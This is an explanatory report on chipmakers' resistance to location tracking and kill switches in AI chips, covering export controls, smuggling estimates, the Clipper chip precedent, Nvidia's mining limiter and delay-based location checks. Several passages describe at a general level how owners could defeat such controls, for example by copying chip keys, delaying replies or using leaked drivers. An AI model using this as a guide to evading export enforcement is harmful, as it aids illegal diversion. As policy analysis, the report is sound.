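# Why chipmakers have resisted remote kill switches and location tracking in AI chips

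## What governments want from AI chips after they are sold

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games and which suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them there. Some lawmakers and researchers have therefore proposed building features into the chips to help enforce the restrictions. A chip could report its location, or someone other than its owner could disable it remotely, using what is usually called a kill switch. Nvidia, by far the largest designer of AI chips, has argued against building in such features, as have trade bodies such as the Semiconductor Industry Association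 (SIA), of which Nvidia is a member. Their objections concern security, customer trust, cost and whether the features would work. By December 2026, however, Nvidia required some foreign customers to run software that shows where their chips are, while it still rejected kill switches.

### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal that depends on being able to count them. AMD and Intel sell competing products, and some large cloud companies design chips mainly for their own data centres. Broadcom, Google's partner in producing its chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. A company can easily locate chips that it keeps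 in its own buildings. Google already tracks the location of its chips for security purposes, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

Most of the designers do not run factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and according to the treaty proposal, perhaps two or three plants can use the process behind most AI chips. High-end AI chips for data centres are also easy to single out. As of 2023, they were less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure as a reason to think that rules for them need not disturb the rest of the industry.

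Some customers buy chips directly from Nvidia, while others buy finished servers from companies such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, or go through distributors (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). There are only a few large distributors, but they sell to many small resellers around the world. The final owner may then rent the chips out by the hour, which is the whole business of the newer cloud companies known as neoclouds. Nvidia can therefore know the server maker well but know very little about the company that runs the server, let alone that company's tenants. When a senator asked about companies that rent out computing power at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that knowing the end users was hard because "obviously they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen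 Huang hearing*).

Under US rules, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert them. They must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid learning about a planned diversion. Location data would therefore seem to matter legally as well as practically, because a company that received a report of its chips in the wrong country could no longer say it had not known.

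### Export controls and diversion

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them in the United States. In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance thresholds, and a year later it tightened the limits. Nvidia then developed a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20. The Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20 too in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July.

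In January 2026 BIS loosened policy further by starting to consider licences for China case by case for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that this change could permit exports of up to a million chips. Far fewer seem to have reached China. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimated in November that about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland. The January rule does not cover Nvidia's newer and faster chips, so the incentive to smuggle those remains.

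Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a place or user that is not allowed to have it. Typically, a company in a permitted country orders servers, signs a statement about who will use them, and ships them on. On 1 October 2026, for example, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, lists this as one of several cases in which investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

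The obvious remedy is to send inspectors, but they might be fooled. A 2026 indictment accuses three men connected with Super Micro of setting out dummy servers, complete with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. Inspection also takes staff, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, found that the enforcement budget of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had fallen in real terms even as its duties grew.

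The dispute over Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how hard it is to establish where chips are after they are sold. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. US officials still suspect that some went to China. A working location check would have narrowed the dispute a good deal, at least for chips that were plugged in.

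Location tracking would not have stopped Megaspeed's main business, which was renting chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The chips in such rentals are at their declared location, and the Chinese customer uses them over the internet. Grunewald notes that this is generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

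Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), the most thorough public estimate, puts the computing power smuggled into China through the end of 2025 at 660,000 "H100-equivalents", with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts for more than one. In physical chips, the central figure is about 466,000. The smuggled chips would provide roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China and about 3 percent of the world's. The estimate excludes remote rental.

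Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, by counting chips that left the legal supply chain and by counting chips that reached users in China. The two counts should be about the same because every smuggled chip has to do both.

The researchers estimated departures by adding up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to account for allegations that might be false and shipments that might never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The median result was about 530,000. They estimated arrivals by multiplying the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, then adding an amount for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave about 700,000. The published figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on departures.

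Epoch AI's estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. It used 25 percent as its middle value, with a range from 10 to 80, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those are reasonable analogies, but not direct evidence of how much chip smuggling is detected. The estimate also relies on Megaspeed's missing chips, which account for about 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents. If Nvidia has found them, around two fifths of the raw evidence on departures disappears. The estimate would fall by less than that, because the model already allows for the possibility that none of those chips reached China.

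Other evidence suggests that the smuggling trade is large, but its size is uncertain. CNAS had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This gap is consistent with smuggling, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, although two countries' trade figures often disagree for more ordinary reasons. Individual shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, could identify only 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million.

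Huang had long said he saw no evidence that chips were being diverted, but in December 2026 he told the Senate committee that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. Now that the smuggling itself is little disputed, the argument is about how to stop it.

### Four different features

At least four features are under discussion, though public debate tends to treat "tracking" and "kill switches" as the same thing. The features differ in what they would let an outsider do to a chip someone else has bought, and in how soon they could be available. Those that require new silicon can only go into future generations of chips. Those that require new firmware, the low-level software stored on a device that starts and controls its hardware, can be added to chips already in use if the owner installs it. Features that run as ordinary software are the quickest to add and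 the easiest to remove.

| Feature | Who would hold the power | Would the owner know? | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | Whoever receives the reports (maker, auditor or government), who gains information only | Normally yes, since the owner runs the software or lets the chip answer outside servers | Software, on recent chips |
| Geofencing: the chip does not work outside a permitted area | Whoever sets the area | Yes if the seller discloses it; otherwise perhaps only after moving the chip | Firmware at least; probably new silicon to withstand a determined owner |
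| Operating licence: the chip stops or slows down when a signed permission expires | Whoever signs the renewals | Yes, because the owner must keep obtaining them | Firmware for a weak version, new silicon for a strong one |
| Kill switch: the chip stops on command | Whoever can send a valid command | Not necessarily, until someone uses it | Firmware and a connection; probably new silicon to prevent removal |

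Of the features governments want, location reporting is the closest to being ready. Most current proposals estimate where a chip is by timing its replies to servers at known positions. They also rely on attestation, in which the chip proves its identity and state by signing with a secret key stored inside it. Advanced chips can already do this. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, says that the method can place a chip in the right country without hardware changes. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, centres on location reporting but would also accept physical checks. A chip that reports its location keeps working wherever it is, and a person still has to decide what to do if it is in the wrong place.

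Geofencing shuts a chip down automatically when it appears to be outside an approved area, instead of leaving that decision to people. This makes mistakes more serious, because a false reading would shut down a lawful customer's machine, while a location report would only have prompted a phone call.

An operating licence need not involve location at all. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips with cryptographic mechanisms that let them perform operations only under a valid licence. The issuer does not have to send anything to stop such a chip; it is enough to withhold the next renewal. A kill switch has the opposite default, since the chip runs until a command arrives. An owner who kept the chip off the internet might never receive the command, whereas a licence would run out on an isolated chip too. For an enforcer, then, the licence is arguably the stronger tool. But a kill switch is much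 easier to hide, and a hidden one would be a backdoor, meaning a way into a device that bypasses its normal security. (A backdoor need not be secret. The word also covers access that a law requires.)

In practice the features can overlap. A regulator that renewed licences only for chips reporting from approved countries would have built a geofence, and one that stopped renewing them for a company it distrusted would have a slow kill switch. Some politicians have wanted to combine the features from the start. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he planned a bill to require both location tracking and a block on starting up chips without the proper export licence. Reuters reported that the block would be technically harder. So chipmakers have some reason to suspect that a request for tracking could lead to a request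 for control. But a chip that only answers a timing signal has no mechanism for switching it off, so an objection to kill switches does not automatically apply to it.

Some researchers want to use the features meant to curb smuggling to enforce AI safety rules or treaties as well. They reason that training the most capable models takes very large numbers of chips, and that chips, unlike data or algorithms, are physical objects that nobody can copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) urges governments to start tracking existing chips closely now, so that a later agreement could build on that work. O'Gara and colleagues think chipmakers could gain too. A government that could see where chips were, and have them deactivated in forbidden countries, would have less reason to extend export controls to third countries, which would leave chipmakers with more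 customers. They concede that a government might need extremely high confidence before it rolled back existing controls.

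## Before 2023: the Clipper chip and limits that chipmakers built themselves

The US government tried to get a feature for its own use into commercial chips long before AI chips were being smuggled. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let officials with legal authority listen in. Companies and the public rejected it, and Nvidia cited the episode in 2025 as an argument against kill switches. But chipmakers have also restricted their own products for business reasons. Nvidia and Intel have both sold processors with some of the hardware's capabilities limited.

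### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls well enough to defeat wiretaps. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), a memoir by a cryptographer who worked at AT&T at the time, describes the government's response. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative encryption chip, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by promising to buy a significant number of the devices at over $1,000 each. Export law gave other companies a reason to cooperate too. At the time, the United States classed encryption products as munitions and would not license strong ones for sale abroad, but it would let products with the new chip go to most foreign customers after an initial review.

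Two Clipper devices began a call by agreeing on a session key, a secret number for that call alone. They then encrypted the call with an algorithm called Skipjack, whose design the NSA kept secret. The unusual part was a 128-bit block that each chip sent along with the call, the Law Enforcement Access Field. According to Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, a 1994 account by an outside reviewer of the system and its programme manager, the field contained:

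- the 80-bit session key, encrypted with a key unique to the sending chip;
- the sending chip's 32-bit serial number;
- a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated partly from the session key, which let the receiving chip test whether the field was valid.

The sending chip encrypted the whole field again with a "family key" that all compatible chips shared.

Key escrow means leaving a copy of a key with a third party, who releases it only on stated conditions. The government split each Clipper chip's unique key into two parts and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and the other to the Treasury. Either part alone looked like random noise, but combining them bit by bit, with a 1 wherever they differed and a 0 wherever they matched, recovered the key.

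To listen to a call, investigators would record it, decrypt the access field with the family key and read the serial number. They would give that number to both agencies and certify that they had legal authority for the wiretap. After receiving the two parts of the chip's unique key, they would combine them, use the unique key to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call.

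The designers divided the work so that no single person could misuse the system. For example, officers from both agencies had to be present whenever technicians programmed chips, and the people who kept the keys did not have the machine that decrypted calls. NIST estimated that the system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Despite the precautions, once somebody obtained a chip's unique key, it could decrypt every call the chip had ever encrypted or ever would, because the key never changed.

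### The flaw that Blaze found

The scheme depended on users being unable to leave out the access field, so a Clipper chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid field from the other side. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unique key, so it could check only the field's checksum and could not verify that the encrypted session key inside was genuine.

Blaze experimented with a related device that the NSA had lent him. Since the checksum was only 16 bits long, a made-up field would pass by chance about once in 65,536 tries. A user could have a computer submit made-up fields to the user's own chip until one passed, then send that one. The other party's chip would accept it and the encryption would be just as strong, but investigators would find nothing useful in the field.

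Officials replied that the trick was too slow to matter for telephone calls. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* quoted Blaze's figure of 28 minutes, and Denning and Smid estimated 42. They added that AT&T's device had no external connection for testing fields, and that later versions of the card Blaze had tested could lock up after too many failures. NIST also pointed out, as Blaze had, that the flaw, which blocked only the access the government had wanted, did not expose users' conversations.

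This kind of failure matters for AI chips because the person with the most reason to defeat a location check is the one who has the chip, and that person can keep trying in private. NIST estimated that Clipper's physical protection would hold for one to four years against specialised laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million, which a large smuggling ring could afford. Opening one AI chip would be less useful if every chip had its own secret key, because the thief could then impersonate only that chip. Clipper relied on shared secrets, so anyone who extracted Skipjack, the family key and the method of creating the access field could have built compatible telephones without government access.

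### Why buyers and companies refused it

The government never made Clipper compulsory. NIST adopted it in February 1994 as a voluntary standard for federal agencies, after asking for comments and receiving 320. Nearly all of those from industry and individuals were opposed, according to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, collected and forwarded 225 of the comments, so the count partly reflects how well the opposition was organised. But in a CNN/Time poll that March, 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip, according to Kehl, Wilson and Bankston's *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015).

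Several of the objections to Clipper closely resemble those raised in the argument over AI chips. Five industry organisations and 200 individuals wanted guarantees that Clipper was not a first step towards banning other forms of encryption. NIST answered that the standard was voluntary and that the administration would not propose such a law. Eight industry organisations said that the standard would make American companies less competitive abroad. Others doubted that criminals would use a telephone that the government had said it could tap. Blaze adds that a growing database of users' keys would have been a very attractive target for eavesdroppers, and that Clipper required special hardware for something that software could increasingly do at almost no cost. Only AT&T brought a full Clipper product to market.

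Accounts differ on which objection mattered most. Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the final blow, while Blaze thinks key escrow would probably have failed without it. Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen participants for *A Milestone in Encryption Control* and concluded that the argument about lost foreign sales was decisive. Not all of the interviewees agreed, and one former NSA official gave more weight to court rulings against the export rules. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's chief lawyer, recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at industry's claim that foreign customers would reject escrowed products. Clipper is therefore good evidence that governments find the argument about lost sales persuasive, but much weaker evidence that it is true.

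The government also offered companies looser export controls in return for a technical feature, much as O'Gara and colleagues would later suggest for AI chips. In October 1996 it agreed to allow exports of somewhat stronger encryption for two years if companies committed to building products with "key recovery", a revised form of escrow. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, formed an alliance to develop such products, and it grew to more than fifty. The industry was evidently willing to negotiate. But the government gave up on key recovery, and in September 1999 it lifted nearly all restrictions on exports of retail encryption anyway. An executive who remembered this might well conclude that waiting is the better strategy. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) remained an official standard, unused, until the institute withdrew it in 2015.

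Clipper differs from the controls proposed for AI chips in at least three ways. The most important is that Clipper gave outsiders access to the content of private conversations. A location check gives them a chip's position, and the key that signs the report cannot decrypt a customer's data. Someone who stole that key could lie about where the chip was, which would weaken enforcement but do the customer little harm. A kill switch is closer to Clipper, because anyone who steals the means of sending the command can directly harm the chip's owner.

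Buyers in the 1990s also had far more alternatives than buyers of advanced AI chips have now. A trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993, against 133 American ones, so the export controls did little to stop anyone from getting encryption.

Finally, the harm that Clipper was meant to prevent mostly didn't happen. Blaze notes that US investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Chip smuggling, by contrast, was already happening on a large scale when lawmakers proposed tracking.

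### Signed firmware and secure boot

Even without escrow, a chipmaker keeps a good deal of control over a chip after selling it, because it can use digital signatures to decide which firmware the chip will run. The maker signs each version of its firmware with its private key. The chip contains the matching public key, or a fingerprint of it, in a form that nobody can change. The chip can use the public key to check that a signature belongs to that exact version of the firmware, but nobody can use the public key to produce a new signature.

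Secure boot applies this check every time the device starts. A small program fixed in the silicon runs first and checks the signature on the next piece of firmware. If the signature is valid, that firmware starts and checks the piece after it, and so on until the whole system is running. Many chips also record the oldest firmware version they will accept, so that nobody can reinstall an earlier one with a known weakness.

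The main purpose is security. A cloud company needs to know that the last tenant did not leave altered firmware on a rented processor. But the same check also stops the owner from removing a restriction by writing different firmware. The maker can add a restriction in an update, although usually only if the owner chooses to install it. The firmware versions of geofencing, operating licences and kill switches would all depend on this arrangement. Their safety would also depend on it, since anyone who obtained the maker's private key could sign their own firmware.

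A signature shows who approved a piece of software, but it cannot show that the approval was wise. Nvidia demonstrated the difference in 2021.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners, who earned Ethereum by running calculations on graphics cards, were buying up cards meant for video games. Nvidia responded by limiting one of its new cards. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the card's driver, the software through which a computer controls it, would recognise the Ethereum calculation and cut its speed by about half. The same announcement introduced a separate line of cards for miners. Nvidia presented these measures as a way of getting cards to gamers, but it also had commercial reasons. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) pointed out that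 mining-only cards would not flood the second-hand gaming market when the boom ended, as used cards had done after the previous boom.

They also doubted that the limit would last, because miners would only need to crack one version of the driver. Nvidia's spokesman replied that the driver was not the only safeguard, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. The card went on sale on 25 February 2021. By the middle of March, Nvidia had accidentally released a driver for software developers that left out much of the limit, so miners did not need to crack one.

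The driver carried Nvidia's signature, so the cards accepted it. Nvidia could not take it back because it had no expiry date and copies were already circulating. Some checks still worked, but Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, blamed Nvidia's own driver team and treated the episode as proof that one weak point is enough to undo such a system.

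In May 2021 Nvidia began shipping cards with revised firmware that would not work with older drivers, and extended the limit to three more models (Smith 2021, *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*). This version worked better, but by August miners had software that recovered about 70 percent of full speed. Early the next year, hackers who had broken into Nvidia's network threatened to publish a way around the limit, according to TechPowerUp. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could remove the limit completely on some cards (The Block 2022, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*). Testers confirmed this on one high-end model, although PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* noted mixed results on others.

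Ethereum then stopped using mining, which removed most of the reason for the limit. Nvidia reportedly dropped the limit in a later driver without mentioning the change in the release notes.

The improved limit held fully for about three months and partly for about a year. That is a poor record for a company that designed the chip, the firmware and the driver, against opponents who stood to earn about $5 a day from each unrestricted card. Smugglers of AI chips have more money at stake. But the mining limit was unusually hard to enforce, because it had to work out what a program was doing from the pattern of its calculations, which miners could disguise. Checking whether a signed licence is valid is much simpler and leaves fewer things to disguise.

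### Intel's paid licences, and who decides after the sale

Intel has used licences of that kind to sell parts of a processor separately, first in 2010 with a cheap desktop processor, the Pentium G6951. Owners could pay about $50 for a code that switched on extra memory inside the chip and a feature that let each core handle two tasks at once. Many customers resented paying to use hardware they already owned, and Intel dropped the scheme the following year.

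Intel later revived the idea for servers, first as Software Defined Silicon and then as Intel On Demand, and launched it with its Xeon processors in January 2023. In some of these processors, Intel had left accelerators switched off. These are circuits that speed up particular jobs, such as compressing or encrypting data. A customer could turn one on later by buying a licence for that individual processor. The server wrote the signed licence into permanent memory on the chip, the chip checked the signature, and the accelerator became available after a restart.

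Technically this is close to an operating licence for AI chips. But a server without Intel's licence keeps all the functions it had when it was bought, while an AI chip would slow down or stop once its operating licence ran out.

Nvidia was careful about the same point in 2021, when it told PC Gamer that older cards would keep their full mining speed (*Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*). When Nvidia extended the limit in May, Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that it would apply only to newly made cards, with a label on the box. Buyers could therefore take the limit into account when deciding whether a card was worth the price. Nvidia spared older cards partly out of necessity, because their owners could have avoided the limit by keeping their old drivers.

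A chipmaker can thus accept a limit that it sets itself and discloses at the sale, but still object to a power that somebody else may use against its customers years later. Disclosing that power is not enough to remove the objection. The government announced Clipper's access to calls on the first day, and buyers still did not want the chip, because they would have had to trust the people who held the keys for as long as they owned the telephone. A chipmaker could print an AI chip's operating licence requirement on the box, as Nvidia did with its mining limit, but the buyer would still depend on whoever signed the renewals.

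## 2023 to early 2025: proposals to locate or license chips after sale

In October 2023, BIS tightened its limits on chip exports to China and asked for ideas about technical features that could support the controls. Over the next year and a half, researchers at several think tanks developed proposals in some detail for operating licences and for location checks based on how long a chip takes to reply. The location check is cheap and could run on chips that customers already own, but a secure licence would require newly designed chips.

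### The researchers and their offer to chipmakers

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, took the request from BIS as a sign of official interest and made the general case for building export rules into chips. It recommended that the White House set up a working group to get the necessary features into every export-controlled data-centre chip. NIST, which had adopted the Clipper standard thirty years earlier, would lead the group. That month, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, described similar mechanisms, so that chips with them could be exempted from export controls.

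Two more technical papers followed in April. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examined how to find out where chips are. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) described the simplest operating licence he thought would work.

The researchers knew that chipmakers would have to do most of the engineering and would want something in return. CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department promise them access to foreign markets if they built the features. For example, the department could agree not to extend export controls to more countries, or it could stop refusing almost all licences for lower-risk customers in China. This would cost the government no money, and the companies had already lost a lot of revenue to the restrictions. The offer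 resembles the one the government made over key recovery in 1996. In December 2024, CNAS published *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*. Its announcement of the paper warned that the existing controls were easy to evade through shell companies and might become too burdensome for exporters.

### Timing a chip's reply

Satellite navigation is poorly suited to locating AI chips. Ordinary GPS signals carry no proof of where they came from, so a cheap transmitter can imitate them. They also often fail to get through data-centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Some newer satellite signals are harder to fake, but O'Gara and colleagues note that chip owners would probably have to install antennas to receive them. Internet addresses are also unreliable, because an owner can send traffic through a computer in another country.

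Delay-based location verification avoids these problems by measuring time instead of trusting a reported position. It uses landmark servers, which are ordinary servers at known positions, and one check works as follows:

1. The landmark server generates a new random number, called a challenge, sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends the result back.
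3. The server stops the timer and uses the chip's public key to check that this particular chip signed this particular challenge.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signature in the second step is a form of attestation, in which the chip signs and an outsider checks the signature, reversing the roles in secure boot. During manufacture, the maker gives each chip its own secret key and records the matching public key. The chip can also use its secret key to sign a report about its own state, such as which firmware version it is running.

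The arithmetic of the fourth step is simple. If the chip is at distance d, the signal has to cover at least 2d, out and back. At a top speed of v this takes at least 2d/v. The measured time t also includes detours, queues and the time the chip needs to sign, so it can only be longer. Therefore

d ≤ v × t / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of at most 100 km.

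If a landmark server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 km. It cannot be in Guangzhou, in southern China, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. But it could well be in Malaysia, since Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 km from Singapore and the southern tip of Malaysia is just across a narrow strait. A second server in Malaysia would not show which country a chip near the border is in, because the chip would be close to both servers. The method can therefore show that a chip is not in China much more easily than it can confirm which of two neighbouring countries it is in.

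IAPS worked through a similar case with real measurements between data centres. For a chip in Tokyo and a landmark server in Osaka, the round trip took about 9.3 milliseconds, so the chip could be at most 933 km from the server, which ruled out China. If the buyer had resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the round trip would have taken about 48.5 milliseconds and the limit would have been 4,848 km. That range includes parts of China, so a regulator would have had a reason to investigate. The limit was more than three times the true distance from Osaka to Shanghai, about 1,360 km, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route and the equipment along the way adds delays.

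### Why a chip can look farther away but not nearer

The chip's owner controls the network around it and can delay a reply, but this only increases t, and with it the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. To make the chip look nearer, the owner would have to get the reply to the server sooner. Each challenge is random and new, so nobody can prepare the signed reply before the chip receives the challenge. Sending the traffic through a computer in a permitted country does not help either, because the signal still has to travel from there to the chip and back.

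A single fast reply therefore proves that the chip was close at that moment, but slow replies, however many, don't show whether it was near or far. Landmark servers would so measure several times in a row and keep only the shortest result. A later outline with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven academics and suggests about twenty measurements.

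A chip's owner can cheat more easily when the verifier wants to find the chip's location than when it only checks whether the chip could be in a forbidden country. To find a location, the verifier combines estimated distances from several servers. An owner who delays the replies to some servers more than others can shift the estimate in a chosen direction. For this reason, IAPS treated the two tasks as separate problems. It considered the narrower check ready to use but thought that finding a chip's location still involved several unsolved difficulties.

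Verifiers must also choose which signal speed to assume. The strict limit uses the speed of light in fibre, but verifiers may want a tighter one. They can measure how long messages normally take between servers at known positions, then draw a curve that gives the likely maximum distance for each delay. The interview-based outline suggests a curve that about 95 percent of such measurements fall within. This gives smaller circles on the map, but an owner with a private line more direct than the public internet could make a chip appear closer than it is.

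The opposite and safest choice is to assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, which no technology can beat. The 4-millisecond reply in Singapore would then place the chip within 600 km, still far short of Guangzhou. But in the Osaka example, the limit for the honest owner in Tokyo would rise from 933 km to about 1,400 km, far enough to reach the Chinese coast. IAPS guessed from some experiments with real ping times that this version might fail to clear lawfully located chips more than half the time. More landmark servers closer to the chips would reduce the problem, at some expense.

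### What the method takes for granted

The most important assumption is that the secret key never leaves the chip. An owner who could copy it to another machine could leave that machine in Singapore to answer the challenges and move the chip anywhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as the main security problem for this kind of location check. Existing chips protect their keys mainly against attacks over a network. According to Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Nvidia did not design this protection to withstand an expert with the chip in a laboratory.

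A GPU also cannot usually connect to the internet by itself. The server's main processor would have to relay its messages, and the designers must make sure that this processor cannot produce the GPU's signatures. Every ten milliseconds spent signing would also add 1,000 km to the limit. A verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but then anyone who found a way to sign faster could keep the chip somewhat farther away than the calculated limit.

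The owner would also have to let the challenges through the network, because data centres normally block unexpected messages from outside. IAPS concluded from this that the method "would not allow any kind of invasive, unilateral monitoring", because the owner chooses whether to respond. That is a fair point, but the choice would not be very free if a government treated silence as a sign of smuggling. Some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open problem.

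Internet routing can also make replies very slow over short distances. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, about nine times the distance. At 100 km per millisecond, such a reply would be consistent with a chip anywhere on Earth. If a lawful data centre had connections like this to all the nearby landmark servers, its chips would keep failing the check through no fault of the owner. Under the interview-based outline, therefore, only a consistent pattern over hours or days would trigger an alarm, and the messages' route would be checked before anyone opened an investigation.

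Finally, the landmark servers must report accurate measurements and be in the right places. IAPS estimated that a few dozen would cover the world, mostly in East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, where permitted and forbidden countries are close together. Servers inside a hostile country would make the estimates more precise, but its government might take them over and falsify their measurements.

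Even if all of this works, the check cannot locate a chip that is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it provides little information between export and installation, when smugglers typically move the chips. A regulator would notice only that some chips had never reported. To use that information, it would need a list of which chips exist and who is supposed to have them. Researchers had proposed such a registry in 2023, and IAPS thought it would make cheating much harder, since a smuggler would need chips registered near their real destination.

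How much these weaknesses matter depends on who is trying to cheat. CNAS distinguished attackers who spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery, those who will spend a good deal but still want to stay hidden, and those who do not mind being discovered. IAPS expected a location check to deter the first group and probably the second, which would have to keep false readings plausible all the time. A government in the third group could defeat the check at some cost, but might occasionally make mistakes. IAPS compared the check to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through. The comparison seems reasonable for a tool that helps inspectors decide where to look.

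IAPS also suggested that regulators might later go further and lock or slow down chips that were in forbidden places or could not prove where they were. The interview-based outline likewise calls slowing down such chips a powerful incentive to comply, to be used only after thorough testing. These proposals gave chipmakers another reason to suspect that tracking would lead to control.

### Tests of the method

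Computer scientists had been locating machines by timing their replies for about twenty years before anyone suggested it for AI chips. One use was to check that cloud companies stored data in the country they had promised. The interview-based outline cites a 2022 study that located machines in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and a 2024 study with similar precision in the United States using 450. That is precise enough to tell most countries apart, but the hard cases for export controls are in Asia, where network routes are less direct. According to the outline, accuracy in each permitted country still needs to be measured.

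Avellar and Grunewald report that a "rudimentary version" of the check has worked on Nvidia's H100. This is useful evidence that a chip already in wide use can do its part in the check without being redesigned, but weaker evidence about how often the check would raise false alarms across thousands of data centres or how well it would withstand an owner's attempts to defeat it. Nvidia later developed its own location software, which it offered to customers as an option in December 2025.

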